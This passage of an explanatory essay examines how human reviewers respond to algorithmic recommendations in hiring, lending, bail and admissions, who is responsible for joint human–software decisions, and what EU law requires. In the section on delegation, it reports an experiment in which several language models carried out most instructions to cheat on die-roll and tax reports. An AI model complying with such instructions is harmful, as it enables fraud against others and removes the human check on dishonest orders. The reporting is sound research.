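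*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington experiment, tested selectivity more directly by reversing the direction of the advice. The researchers asked 528 people, described as American in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, to screen applicants for 16 jobs, half high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. Participants had four minutes per job to read a description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. All the applicants were men, and their names and membership of student and ethnic associations indicated whether they were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. To find applicants of similar quality, the researchers had other people rate the work histories beforehand.

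Wilson and colleagues simulated the AI so that they could set its bias. The severe version that matched American stereotypes recommended every white applicant and no others for high-status jobs, and did the opposite for low-status jobs. The severe version that went against the stereotypes reversed both patterns. The moderate versions recommended applicants at rates based on the biases of real language models. Each participant also screened one set of applicants with no AI and another with an unbiased AI.

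Without AI, or with the unbiased AI, people picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the AI favoured a group, people favoured that group too, up to 90 per cent of the time. They followed advice that contradicted racial stereotypes about as closely as advice that confirmed them. Neither their beliefs about race and status nor their hiring experience made a detectable difference. Their opinion of the recommendations did matter, although people who considered the advice poor or unimportant still followed it in some circumstances.

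These results count strongly against selective adherence, at least in this setting. They are weaker evidence that people follow advice they could have recognised as wrong. If five applicants are about equally good and a reviewer has to choose three, taking the recommended ones saves effort without harming the employer. No single choice is a mistake, but the pattern across choices is unfair, and a person who sees only a few sets of résumés is unlikely to notice it.

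The result is still morally bad, because people who had shown no racial preference without the software ended up acting on the software's preference. In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), two members of the team argue that discrimination and the reviewer's loss of autonomy can reinforce each other. Judging by the experiment, a recruiter could sincerely say that she doesn't care about an applicant's race and still pick nine of every ten white applicants the software recommends.

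In an earlier experiment, published in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that people respond unevenly to risk scores. Members of the public, recruited online, estimated defendants' risk with the help of an algorithm. Its advice tended to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. The participants weren't judges and no defendant's freedom depended on their estimates, but the study helped to establish that testing the software alone doesn't show how fair people's decisions will be when they use it.

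A 2021 experiment by Green and Chen, as Lee and colleagues summarise it, found that seeing a risk assessment can change how much weight people give to risk compared with other considerations. The assessment can therefore undermine a policy's aims even when it makes people's forecasts more accurate. An underwriter who sees "22 per cent risk of default" in large type may change her forecast, but she may also start to care more about default and less about what a refusal would do to the applicant. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model doesn't allow for this change in her values, because it assumes that software can supply the probability while people keep their own payoffs.

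### Too little time

A hurried reviewer has more reason to rely on a score, because it takes far less time to read than the file. Lee and colleagues cite laboratory research in which people under time pressure anchored on the algorithm's output. The Washington participants had four minutes, or at most 48 seconds per résumé, which may help explain why they followed the AI so closely. But they all had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show how much it mattered.

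Time pressure also makes it harder to say whether a reviewer has done anything wrong. An underwriter with forty files an hour has 90 seconds for each. If she spends ten minutes on an applicant whose file looks odd, she has no time for five or six others. The workload her manager set already determines how much independent judgement most applicants will get.

### Blame

A reviewer may also expect more blame for wrongly overriding the software than for following its bad advice. She can defend following it by saying that she followed procedure, but if she overrides it and is wrong, people will ask why she thought she knew better.

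The effect of this is easy to calculate. Let q be the chance, in her opinion, that the recommendation is wrong. Let F be the blame she expects for following a wrong recommendation, and O the blame for overriding a right one. If she only wants to avoid blame, she will override when

qF > (1 − q)O,

which is the same as q > O/(O + F). If the two kinds of blame are equal, she overrides whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If she expects three times as much blame for a mistaken override, she needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that the software is wrong. She will then leave alone a recommendation that she thinks has a 70 per cent chance of being wrong.

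Unequal blame can also lead reviewers to reject good advice. If a hospital blames a doctor three times as much for following wrong advice from software as for overruling correct advice, she overrides whenever q is above 25 per cent, and so rejects some advice that she believes is probably right. Unequal blame can therefore cause either mistake, even in a reviewer who has no bias about machines and has read the file carefully.

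Kentucky's bail judges may have been responding to blame of this kind when they became more lenient after the state recommended leniency. Lee and colleagues also mention research in which people deferred to an algorithm because they felt it had restricted their authority. But in another study they cite, workers who screened calls to a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

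### Loyalty to the employer

A reviewer who notices that the software discriminates may still decide that objecting isn't her job. After the JRC experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals. The interviewees distinguished their own biases from their organisation's, saw themselves as representing their employer's perspective, and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) summarises this as professionals often putting company interests ahead of fairness.

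Profit and fairness conflicted in the experiment. Applicants recommended by the generic AI repaid about 5 points more than those recommended by the fair AI, so a banker who cared only about profit had a reason to prefer the AI that discriminated. Yet the professionals followed both AIs equally. Loyalty to the employer appeared in what 13 volunteers said about their jobs, but not in the choices of the other 1,398 people, who had no employer to please while they took part.

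Loyalty also isn't obviously a fault. A bank and its customers would have good reason to worry about an analyst who replaced the bank's lending policy with her own idea of who deserves a house. But if she defers to the bank on moral questions, the human-decides claim fails in her case, because she has the formal power to decide but uses it to apply her managers' judgement.

The interviewees wanted more guidance on when to override the software. Without it, a loyal employee has to guess whether her company would rather she accept the software's recommendation or protect the company from a discrimination claim. Aylin Caliskan says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that she doesn't want to place all the responsibility on the people who use AI, because the scientists who build it know the risks.

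### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also get worse at their jobs. A trainee underwriter who has always seen the software's score before opening a file has never had to judge one without it. If she rarely learns what happened to the people she approved, and never learns what would have happened to those she refused, she can't tell which of her hunches are good. A bank's senior analysts may spot the software's mistakes today because they learned on files without scores. Their successors might have the same authority to overrule the software but be much worse at spotting its mistakes.

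This worry is plausible, but experiments that last a few minutes can't test it. The closest evidence is the JRC interviewees' complaint that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's. People would fail to acquire skill under those conditions, but the complaint doesn't show that anyone has lost it.

### Admissions officers who barely moved

The best evidence that experienced people can resist a score comes from real decisions at a highly selective American university. Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether admissions officers would treat the same applicant differently if they saw a higher or lower score. Because it would be unethical to knowingly give applicants scores that were too low, they built two models that were about equally accurate, one trained on a single year of past admissions and the other on two years. The models gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to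 10, to 73 per cent of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, the researchers chose at random which model's score the officers would see.

Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.0 per cent when officers saw the lower score and about 4.4 per cent when they saw the higher one. The estimated difference is 0.42 percentage points with a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be chance. If officers had been following the scores, a gap of four or five points between the models should have affected admissions more than a gap of one, but Lee and colleagues found no such pattern.

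This result is slightly less reassuring than it sounds, because the confidence interval runs up to about 1.1 percentage points, which would raise a 4 per cent chance of admission by more than a quarter. But Lee and colleagues also looked separately at applicants who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model, and who were much more likely to get in, and found no benefit from the higher score there either.

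Officers admitted a larger share of applicants at each higher score, but the same pattern would appear if no officer had ever looked at a score, because Lee and colleagues had trained both models to predict whom the university would admit. The pattern therefore doesn't support their inference that the scores matter to decisions. Similarly, in the Dane County trial, the judge's decisions matched most of the recommendations she had never seen.

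Lee and colleagues offer two interpretations of their main result. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have given it some weight while sensibly ignoring small differences. The experiment can't show which is right. It also didn't test advice that researchers knew to be bad, since the two scores were equally defensible. An officer who never looked at a score would pass this test perfectly, but would also learn nothing from good advice. The study shows that an arbitrary choice between two models had little effect on who was admitted, which is valuable for applicants, but it doesn't show that the officers would have caught a mistake.

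### Why the results differ

The four experiments seem to support incompatible views of the human reviewer, but they differ in almost every respect that might matter.

| Study | Who decided | Stakes | Information beyond the score | How the advice varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers in Greece | An exercise in a survey, with €0.50 to charity | A list showing which answers were correct | The same wrong mark, from a colleague or an AI, too harsh or too lenient | The AI label added 0.30 points to the error on harsh marks and had no clear effect on lenient ones |
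| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Germany and Italy | A few euros for the professional and the applicant | Six facts about each applicant, of which the generic AI used all and the fair AI four | No AI, a fair AI or a generic AI, with an explanation of which it was | They followed the strongest advice 55 per cent of the time, from either AI |
| Wilson and colleagues | 528 people in the United States | Invented applicants | Five résumés of similar quality, with four minutes to read them | No AI, an unbiased AI, or bias in either direction | They favoured the AI's preferred group up to 90 per cent of the time |
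| Lee and colleagues | Officers at one American university | Real admissions | Full applications, including letters that the models had not used | The higher or lower of two equally accurate scores | The higher score added 0.42 percentage points, which could be chance |

Differences in the information reviewers had can't by themselves explain the results. They may explain why admissions officers and the Washington participants responded differently. The officers could read recommendation letters, which the models had never used, whereas the Washington participants had five similar résumés and little reason to prefer any of them. A score matters more to someone who has no other way to break a tie. But the Greek teachers had all the information they needed to work out the exact mark, and they still didn't fully correct the error. The JRC's professionals had no information that the generic AI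 lacked, yet they mostly ignored its advice.

Expertise doesn't explain why reviewers follow bad advice or reject good advice either. The teachers, who deferred to a harsh AI, were experienced, and so were most of the JRC's professionals, who didn't defer to good advice. In the Washington experiment, people who had hired before followed the AI as much as people who hadn't.

The form of the advice looks like a more promising explanation. The university presented its score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and no applicant advanced or failed because of it. The teachers, by contrast, received a finished mark, and the Washington participants received the names of people to interview. Turning a 7 out of 10 into a decision takes more effort than accepting a ready-made one. In Kentucky, an explicit recommendation changed bail decisions even though judges already had the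 risk levels, which fits this explanation. The JRC experiment fits it less well, because its AI also graded each applicant but had little influence.

Some of the conflict may come from what the researchers measured. The teachers could move a mark by any amount, so their experiment could detect a small change of mind. Admission is a yes-or-no decision, and the university rejected about 95 per cent of applicants. An officer might think slightly better of an applicant with an 8 than if she had a 6, but still reject her. The experiments also made different comparisons. Goulas and colleagues kept the mark at 5 and varied who had apparently given it, whereas Lee and colleagues varied the score and kept its source the same. It could therefore be true both that teachers care about the source and that officers ignore the score.

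Real stakes might make people more careful too. Of the four experiments, only the admissions one involved decisions that affected a real applicant's future, but it was also the only one in which the reviewers had colleagues, a manager and a reputation, so it is unclear which of these protected the applicants, if any did. The judges and recruiters in the field studies also acted on real cases, and their responses ranged from a shift of a few percentage points in Dane County to a much larger one in Kentucky.

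None of the four experiments varied the time available, the blame for a mistaken override, the employer's wishes or the reviewer's years of experience. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which reports a randomised experiment on 2,784 people, notes that researchers know surprisingly little about the psychological factors that make this kind of collaboration succeed or fail. This gap matters most for workers such as the underwriter with forty files an hour, who has 90 seconds to consider a finished recommendation and knows that her manager will see every override. The admissions officers worked under almost the opposite conditions, so we can infer little from their independence about how she would act.

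## Who is responsible when a person and a system decide together?

An underwriter who reviews forty files an hour will eventually sign a refusal she would have stopped if she had read the file properly. When the applicant complains, the underwriter can blame the software, her manager can blame her, and the vendor can blame the bank. "Responsible" has several meanings, so whether any of them has a good answer depends partly on what the applicant wants to know.

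### Causing, blaming, explaining and paying

Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a nurse a loan because a credit bureau put another woman's missed payment on her file, and the underwriter agrees. The bureau, the software and the underwriter all helped to cause the refusal, but that doesn't necessarily mean any of them deserves blame. The bank may owe the nurse an explanation even if nobody there did anything wrong. A court might also make a company pay her even if none of its employees was at fault.

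Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, separates blame from the duty to respond for a harm, using an example from Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver, through bad luck, runs over a child. He caused the death but isn't to blame for it. If the parents ask him what happened, though, he can't just say it had nothing to do with him. Kiener calls this duty to respond "strict moral answerability". A person has it if she caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Under strict liability in law, by contrast, a person may have to pay or face punishment however careful she was. The lorry driver has to show that he took care, but doing so clears him of blame.

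Many philosophers think a person is answerable only for what reflects her own judgement, which would mean the driver is not answerable. Kiener admits that he has no conclusive argument against them. But the nurse would probably want somebody to find out what went wrong and tell her, which fits his view.

A person is usually to blame for what happened only if they had control over it, knew the relevant facts, and had a fair chance to act otherwise.

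### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can leave nobody who meets these conditions. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual how it will behave, and by using the machine she accepts responsibility for the results. For example, she is responsible if she burns down her house with a normal candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

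Matthias's examples include an office lift that learns from the building's traffic. One day it keeps an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody gave the lift a bad command, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so it makes some errors in normal operation. Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" in which nobody has enough control to be blamed fairly.

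This argument is strongest for systems that keep learning while people use them. It doesn't apply to the German banks' if-then rules, because Matthias holds programmers responsible for software they write line by line. Jobindex's recruitment software learned from data, but the company didn't retrain it during the study, so Jobindex could have tested the same model its recruiters were using. Matthias would reply that nobody can read what a trained neural network has stored, and that tests show only how it behaves on the cases somebody thought to try.

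He also dismisses statistical knowledge. Even if 97 per cent of lifts run almost perfectly, he says, a particular lift may not, so the figure can't settle who is responsible. That seems wrong for lending. A bank can estimate that 60 of the next 1,000 borrowers it approves will default, without knowing which 60. If it approves the loans anyway, it has accepted those defaults and their effects on the borrowers, and it is fair to ask the bank why 60 was acceptable.

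Another of Matthias's examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a tumour, which also meant more false alarms. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold them responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the machine's limits. Perhaps nobody should blame them, but they decided which kind of error was worse, and a healthy patient who spent a month believing she had cancer could reasonably ask them to defend that decision.

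### Who answers for a foreseeable result?

Some critics deny that there is a responsibility gap. According to *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025), a gap would arise only if the machine had agency, or something close enough to it that the machine itself might sometimes be morally responsible. Otherwise we can judge a doctor who uses AI as we judge any doctor, by what she did with the information she had. If a patient has an unforeseeable allergic reaction to a drug, no one is to blame, and nobody thinks a new theory of responsibility is needed.

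Matthias accepts that society bears the loss in some accidents, such as when a Mars rover falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. The dispute is therefore about how much the errors of learning software resemble such accidents. A bank's mistaken loan refusals mostly don't resemble them, because the bank knows in advance that there will be some.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) assigns responsibility to several layers of people, from those who choose what the software should maximise to those who deploy it and those who use it. A company can shift some responsibility to its customers by warning them or offering a safer design, but this "does not dissolve responsibility; it grades it". For example, if a vendor warned that its scores were unreliable for people who had recently moved to the country, a bank that ignored the warning would deserve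 more of the blame for refusing them, and the vendor less. The scheme is less helpful when a bank keeps the vendor's default settings because nobody thought about them. There is then no intention to trace, though the bank is still at fault for not asking about the settings.

Kiener goes further than either reply and argues that AI creates too many responsible people rather than too few. Suppose an applicant would normally score 615 and the bank's cut-off is 590. The credit bureau takes off 10 points because she has four credit cards, the vendor's model takes off 10 for a gap in her employment, and the bank raises its cut-off to 600. She scores 595 and doesn't get the loan. If any one of the three had made no change, she would have got it. On Kiener's view, each of them is answerable for the refusal because each contributed to it, provided each had a duty to guard against unfair refusals.

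Now suppose the bureau and the vendor each take off 20 points. Either deduction alone would have put her below 600, so each company can truthfully say that she would have failed without its deduction. Kiener rejects this excuse. Following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, he argues that one person's responsibility doesn't shrink because somebody else did the same thing.

In his view, duties also depend on roles. Everyone who develops or uses a hiring algorithm should guard against discrimination, but an engineer does this by building in safeguards, a tester by trying unusual cases, and an executive by making sure commercial goals don't crowd out ethical ones.

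A rejected applicant might hear explanations from all of them and still feel that nobody had taken the blame. Kiener replies that if the explanations reveal no fault, it is unclear what blame would add. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, suggest that the argument about AI repeats an older one about what responsibility is, especially how much weight to give reactions such as resentment. People who think responsibility is mainly about when resentment is justified will still see a gap in cases where Kiener sees many responsible people.

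### Two hundred recommendations a day

The conditions for blame are easier to apply to a particular job. Suppose an analyst has to sign off 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day. Opening a file, reading the recommendation and signing it takes one minute per file, or 200 minutes in total, which leaves 280 minutes for checking. If a proper check takes 14 minutes, she can check 20 files. If 10 of the 200 recommendations are wrong and she chooses files at random, she will catch one of them on average and sign the other nine.

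| | Control | Knowledge | A fair chance to act otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Can reject any recommendation | Doesn't know which nine are wrong | Can check one more file only by skipping another |
| Manager | Sets the quota | Can work out that about nine errors will get through | Can lower the quota, hire staff or refer fewer files |
| Vendor | Designs the model and its recommendations | Should know the error rate, but may not know the quota | Can improve the model, warn the bank or refuse the sale |

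The analyst isn't to blame for the nine errors, even though her signature is on every file. She would be to blame for missing something obvious in the minute she had, such as a salary of £3,000 a year for a hospital consultant, or for spending the 280 minutes on her phone. She might also be at fault if she signed a statement that she had reviewed every file, though less so if she would have lost her job for refusing.

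The manager has a much weaker excuse. He doesn't know the names of the nine applicants, but he can still know that his quota will produce about nine errors a day. To have every file checked, at 15 minutes each, he would need more than six times as many analysts. He may reasonably decide that this costs too much, and his superiors may have fixed the budget. But the person who decided to accept nine errors a day instead of paying to prevent them, not the analyst, should have to defend that decision.

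The vendor's share of the blame depends on what it told the bank. If it said that one recommendation in twenty was wrong and that each check took 15 minutes, it gave the bank what it needed to set a sensible quota. If it sold the software on the promise that one analyst could clear 200 files a day, it could have foreseen the nine errors, just as the manager could. Legal liability may be divided differently, and in *Mobley v. Workday* an American court is still deciding how far a vendor can be held liable.

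### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often blame the human operator closest to a system's failure, even when that person had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The difference is that the operator protects the technological system by taking the blame, while a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

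Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water couldn't get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error.

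The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, but they had kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. The operators did make the accident worse, and Elish doesn't claim they were blameless, but she objects that the public story left out the managers, designers and regulators who had decided what the operators could see and do.

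The analyst with 200 files is in a similar position inside the bank, because her signature is on a bad loan and the file doesn't mention the quota. But Elish studied famous accidents, and we can't infer from them how often lenders or employers blame the nearest person. In the cases against Earnest and iTutorGroup, the company paid, not an underwriter or a recruiter. People look for a culprit after a meltdown, but a bank may never discover that it refused a good borrower, so the more common problem for refused applicants may be that no one is blamed.

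### What people ask a machine to do

The manager and the vendor give their instructions before any case arises, so it matters whether people behave worse when they instruct a machine than when they act themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested this. In the first, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

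The researchers randomly assigned participants either to report the rolls themselves or to use one of three methods to instruct simple software to report them. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were nearly the same.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each roll | About 95% |
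| Software following rules | Wrote what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Software trained on examples | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest dataset | About 50% |
| Software given a goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of lying. A participant who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to admit to herself that she is asking for a lie. If she instead turns a dial towards profit, the software works out how to cheat, and she can tell herself that she never asked it to.

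That explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't settle it. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. They also hadn't expected honesty to fall from 95 to 75 per cent under explicit rules, because such rules left little room for denial. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant choosing at random would have counted as honest 14 per cent of the time, which is close to the result. The main findings held when the researchers measured the reported rolls instead, so the classification alone didn't create them. But some participants may have seen the middle of the dial as a sensible compromise, without noticing that anything less than full accuracy meant a false report.

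When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for cheating, and in the die-roll task there was no evidence that they asked for more of it from machines than from humans. In a tax task, where the tax went to the Red Cross, they intended human agents to declare 85.0 per cent of their income and machines 82.9 per cent. The agents differed far more in how often they complied. Humans carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, although they earned more by complying. Four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95 per cent of these instructions in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. These are old models, and newer ones may refuse more often.

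A person who is told to carry out an unfair decision can act as a check on whoever gives the instruction. If a manager tells an underwriter to reject applicants from a certain housing estate, she may refuse or report him, but that check is lost if he gives the instruction to software instead. How much is lost depends on how willing the underwriter is to object, and the professionals interviewed after the European Commission's experiment were unwilling to challenge their employers.

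None of this shows that lenders who set broad goals treat applicants worse. The participants were lying for at most 25 cents, and every roll had a correct answer. A bank that tells its software to maximise profit isn't lying to anyone, and its managers have to worry about colleagues, regulators and records. The experiments suggest that a lender who would be ashamed to write a rule against some group might be comfortable asking for fewer defaults without looking at how the software achieves them, but nobody has tested this on lenders. Shame doesn't always prevent explicit rules either. According to Massachusetts, Earnest wrote one against people without green cards.

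Delegation can also make people less selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in one kind of group game. It also describes an experiment on sharing money in which people tended to pick human agents who would give the least away. People can therefore use other people, as well as AI, to avoid an awkward moral choice.

### Feeling responsible for a crash

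Reviewers may also feel less responsible when software narrows their options. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies shown on video. After each video, participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI had greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from. At the end, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

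Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also made better decisions, because in the first nine emergencies the AI always left the correct action available. Whether people had two, four or six options made no detectable difference to how responsible they felt or how well they chose. Participants could always reject every available action, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. According to the paper's abstract, the restrictions didn't change how responsible people held the AI, but the results include a significant difference in this measure between those with one option and those with six.

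The researchers arranged the last emergency so that every action led to a crash, because they wanted every participant to experience one. Participants with two or more options felt more responsible than those with fewer, even though none of them could have prevented the crash. A bank could produce the same feeling in an analyst by giving her buttons marked "approve" and "refer" and having someone else reject nearly everything she refers. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices", which make oversight neither effective nor morally responsible.

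The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. It doesn't show whether judges or recruiters would react the same way. A participant learned at once that the drone had crashed, while a recruiter rarely finds out that an applicant she rejected would have been excellent. A judge has years of training and a public duty to give reasons, which might keep her feeling responsible even if the software left her only one sensible option.

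### Has the moral choice left human hands?

The delegation claim is most convincing for a system like Matthias's lift. For example, a lender might set its software to minimise defaults and let it adjust itself every night. After six months, the software has begun to refuse people who apply from old phones. Nobody chose this, predicted it or knows about it, so nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

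Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that gaps in responsibility are sometimes welcome, and that autonomous machines have the advantage of letting us embrace some of them. The idea has some appeal when every option wrongs somebody. A bail judge may have to choose between separating a mother from her children and leaving a witness in danger, and a machine could spare the judge from living with that choice. But it would leave the mother or the witness with nobody to ask for a reason, and that harm seems to outweigh the judge's relief.

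Even the lender with the self-adjusting software made a choice, since somebody decided to let it run for six months without checking whom it refused. Most systems that courts, banks and recruiters have used are simpler. With Virginia's diversion target, or the age limits allegedly used by iTutorGroup, the moral choice moved to people who made it earlier and for everyone at once. This describes most of the evidence best, and it counts against the delegation claim.

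It fits the German loans less well, because control over them was divided among so many people. Business ethicists call this the problem of "many hands", which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) defines as a bad outcome at a company where so many people were involved that no individual is clearly responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), citing the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, warns that responsibility for autonomous AI may be spread so widely that it has little force. In the case of the applicant with 595 points, the 10-point deduction and the slightly stricter cut-off are both easy to defend, so all three organisations could give her a reasonable answer even if none of them had considered whether she should get the loan.

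Kiener describes a dilemma in which it is impractical to make everyone who contributed answer for the result, but arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. He suggests that a suitable person can volunteer. By declaring that she takes responsibility, she gives others permission to hold her to account, which removes the injustice of singling her out. Massachusetts required something similar in its settlement with Earnest, which called for an oversight team with a named chair, although a chair appointed under a settlement is not exactly a volunteer. The arrangement can work only if the person taking responsibility has the power to change the model and the cut-off, because otherwise the company has just appointed someone to take the blame.

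## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

Many laws on automated decisions apply only if no person took part, so a company's duties can depend on whether an employee looked at the file. Because a company could easily avoid these duties by adding a reviewer, some lawmakers and regulators now ask for meaningful human involvement, which means the reviewer must have the authority, information and time to change the outcome. For example, an analyst who has the authority to reject recommendations but signs 200 a day may not have time to review them, and it is unclear whether anyone has a legal duty to give her that time.

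### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

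A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. In all three cases, she must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company that violates it breaks the law even if nobody complains. That helps applicants who don't know that software refused them.

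The weak point of Article 22 is the word "solely". Suppose a bank automatically refuses 1,000 online applicants a month, then hires a clerk to click "confirm" on each refusal. If "solely" means that no human did anything at all, the clerk's click is enough to stop Article 22 from applying. The applicants then lose their right to human intervention, although every one of them gets the same answer as before.

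Green (2022) warns in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules of this kind may encourage companies and agencies to add a person who merely rubber-stamps decisions. Regulators have rejected the literal reading. Green quotes European data protection authorities, who said that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the UK's Information Commissioner, who said that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22. These statements rule out a reviewer who only clicks "confirm", but they don't settle how much more a reviewer must do.

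### When a score is already a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after Schufa, the German credit bureau, gave it negative information about her. She asked Schufa to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. Schufa told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions, the same defence Workday offers in *Mobley*.

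In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU rejected that defence on the facts before it. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that Schufa calculated the score automatically, and the referring German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court held that a score with such a "determining role" is itself an automated decision by the credit bureau, even though a bank acts on it later.

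The Court was also worried that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bureau would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how the bureau calculated it. OQ would have had a right to information that no company was both able and obliged to give her.

This ruling seriously weakens the legal claim that a human decides, because it makes the law depend on whether a person influences the outcome, not just on whether one is present. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling rests on a factual finding about what banks do with low scores. The German banks that Züger and colleagues describe combine the Schufa score with their own rating and send uncertain cases to an analyst, so the same score might count as a decision at one bank and only as evidence at another.

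The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of a score's influence. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low Schufa score. If it would have refused 95 of them anyway because of their income and debts, the score changed only two decisions. If it would have refused 40 anyway, the score changed 57. In the Dane County trial, the judge's decisions matched most of the recommendations she had never seen, and a bank's decisions might likewise match a score without being caused by it. To decide whether a score has a determining role, a court should ask what the bank would have done without it, although few applicants could afford to find out.

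Another difficulty is who should do the reviewing. If Schufa has made the decision, then Schufa has to offer the human intervention, even if a national law authorises its scoring. Its employee can correct a missed payment that belongs to somebody else, but can't lend OQ money. If the corrected score is still slightly too low, OQ needs someone at the bank to make an exception, and the judgment gives her no new right to one.

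### An explanation she can use

In 2025 the CJEU considered what such an applicant can find out. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent suggested that her credit was very good, which did not explain the refusal.

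The Court held that the GDPR gives a person in CK's position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation has to help her understand the result well enough to contest it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

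Suppose a company requires 600 points and an applicant has 580. It could tell her that she would have scored 605 if she had lived at her current address for three years instead of one. She could then prove that she has lived there for four years. She could also object that a recent move is weak evidence of whether someone will pay a phone bill. But this explanation, like the notices American lenders must send, would not justify the 600-point cut-off.

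Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. It also ruled that Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

The right to this explanation applies to decisions under Article 22. If an employee of the phone company had considered CK's circumstances and given the score only modest weight, CK might have received a better decision but had a weaker claim to know how the score worked. She would still have been entitled to see her personal data and have errors corrected. A company that wants to avoid explaining its software therefore has a reason to say that a human made the decision, even if the human did little.

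CK's case also shows how slowly such a right can take effect. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her a proper explanation. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the Vienna authorities refused, saying the company had already met its obligations, although it had told her nothing new. The CJEU's ruling on what the company had to tell her came more than five years after the Austrian court's decision.

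### What the AI Act asks of reviewers and their employers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 avoids the problem with "solely" by regulating a list of high-risk systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. The list includes software that screens job applicants, assesses consumers' creditworthiness or helps judges apply the law. The Act divides the work of enabling human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

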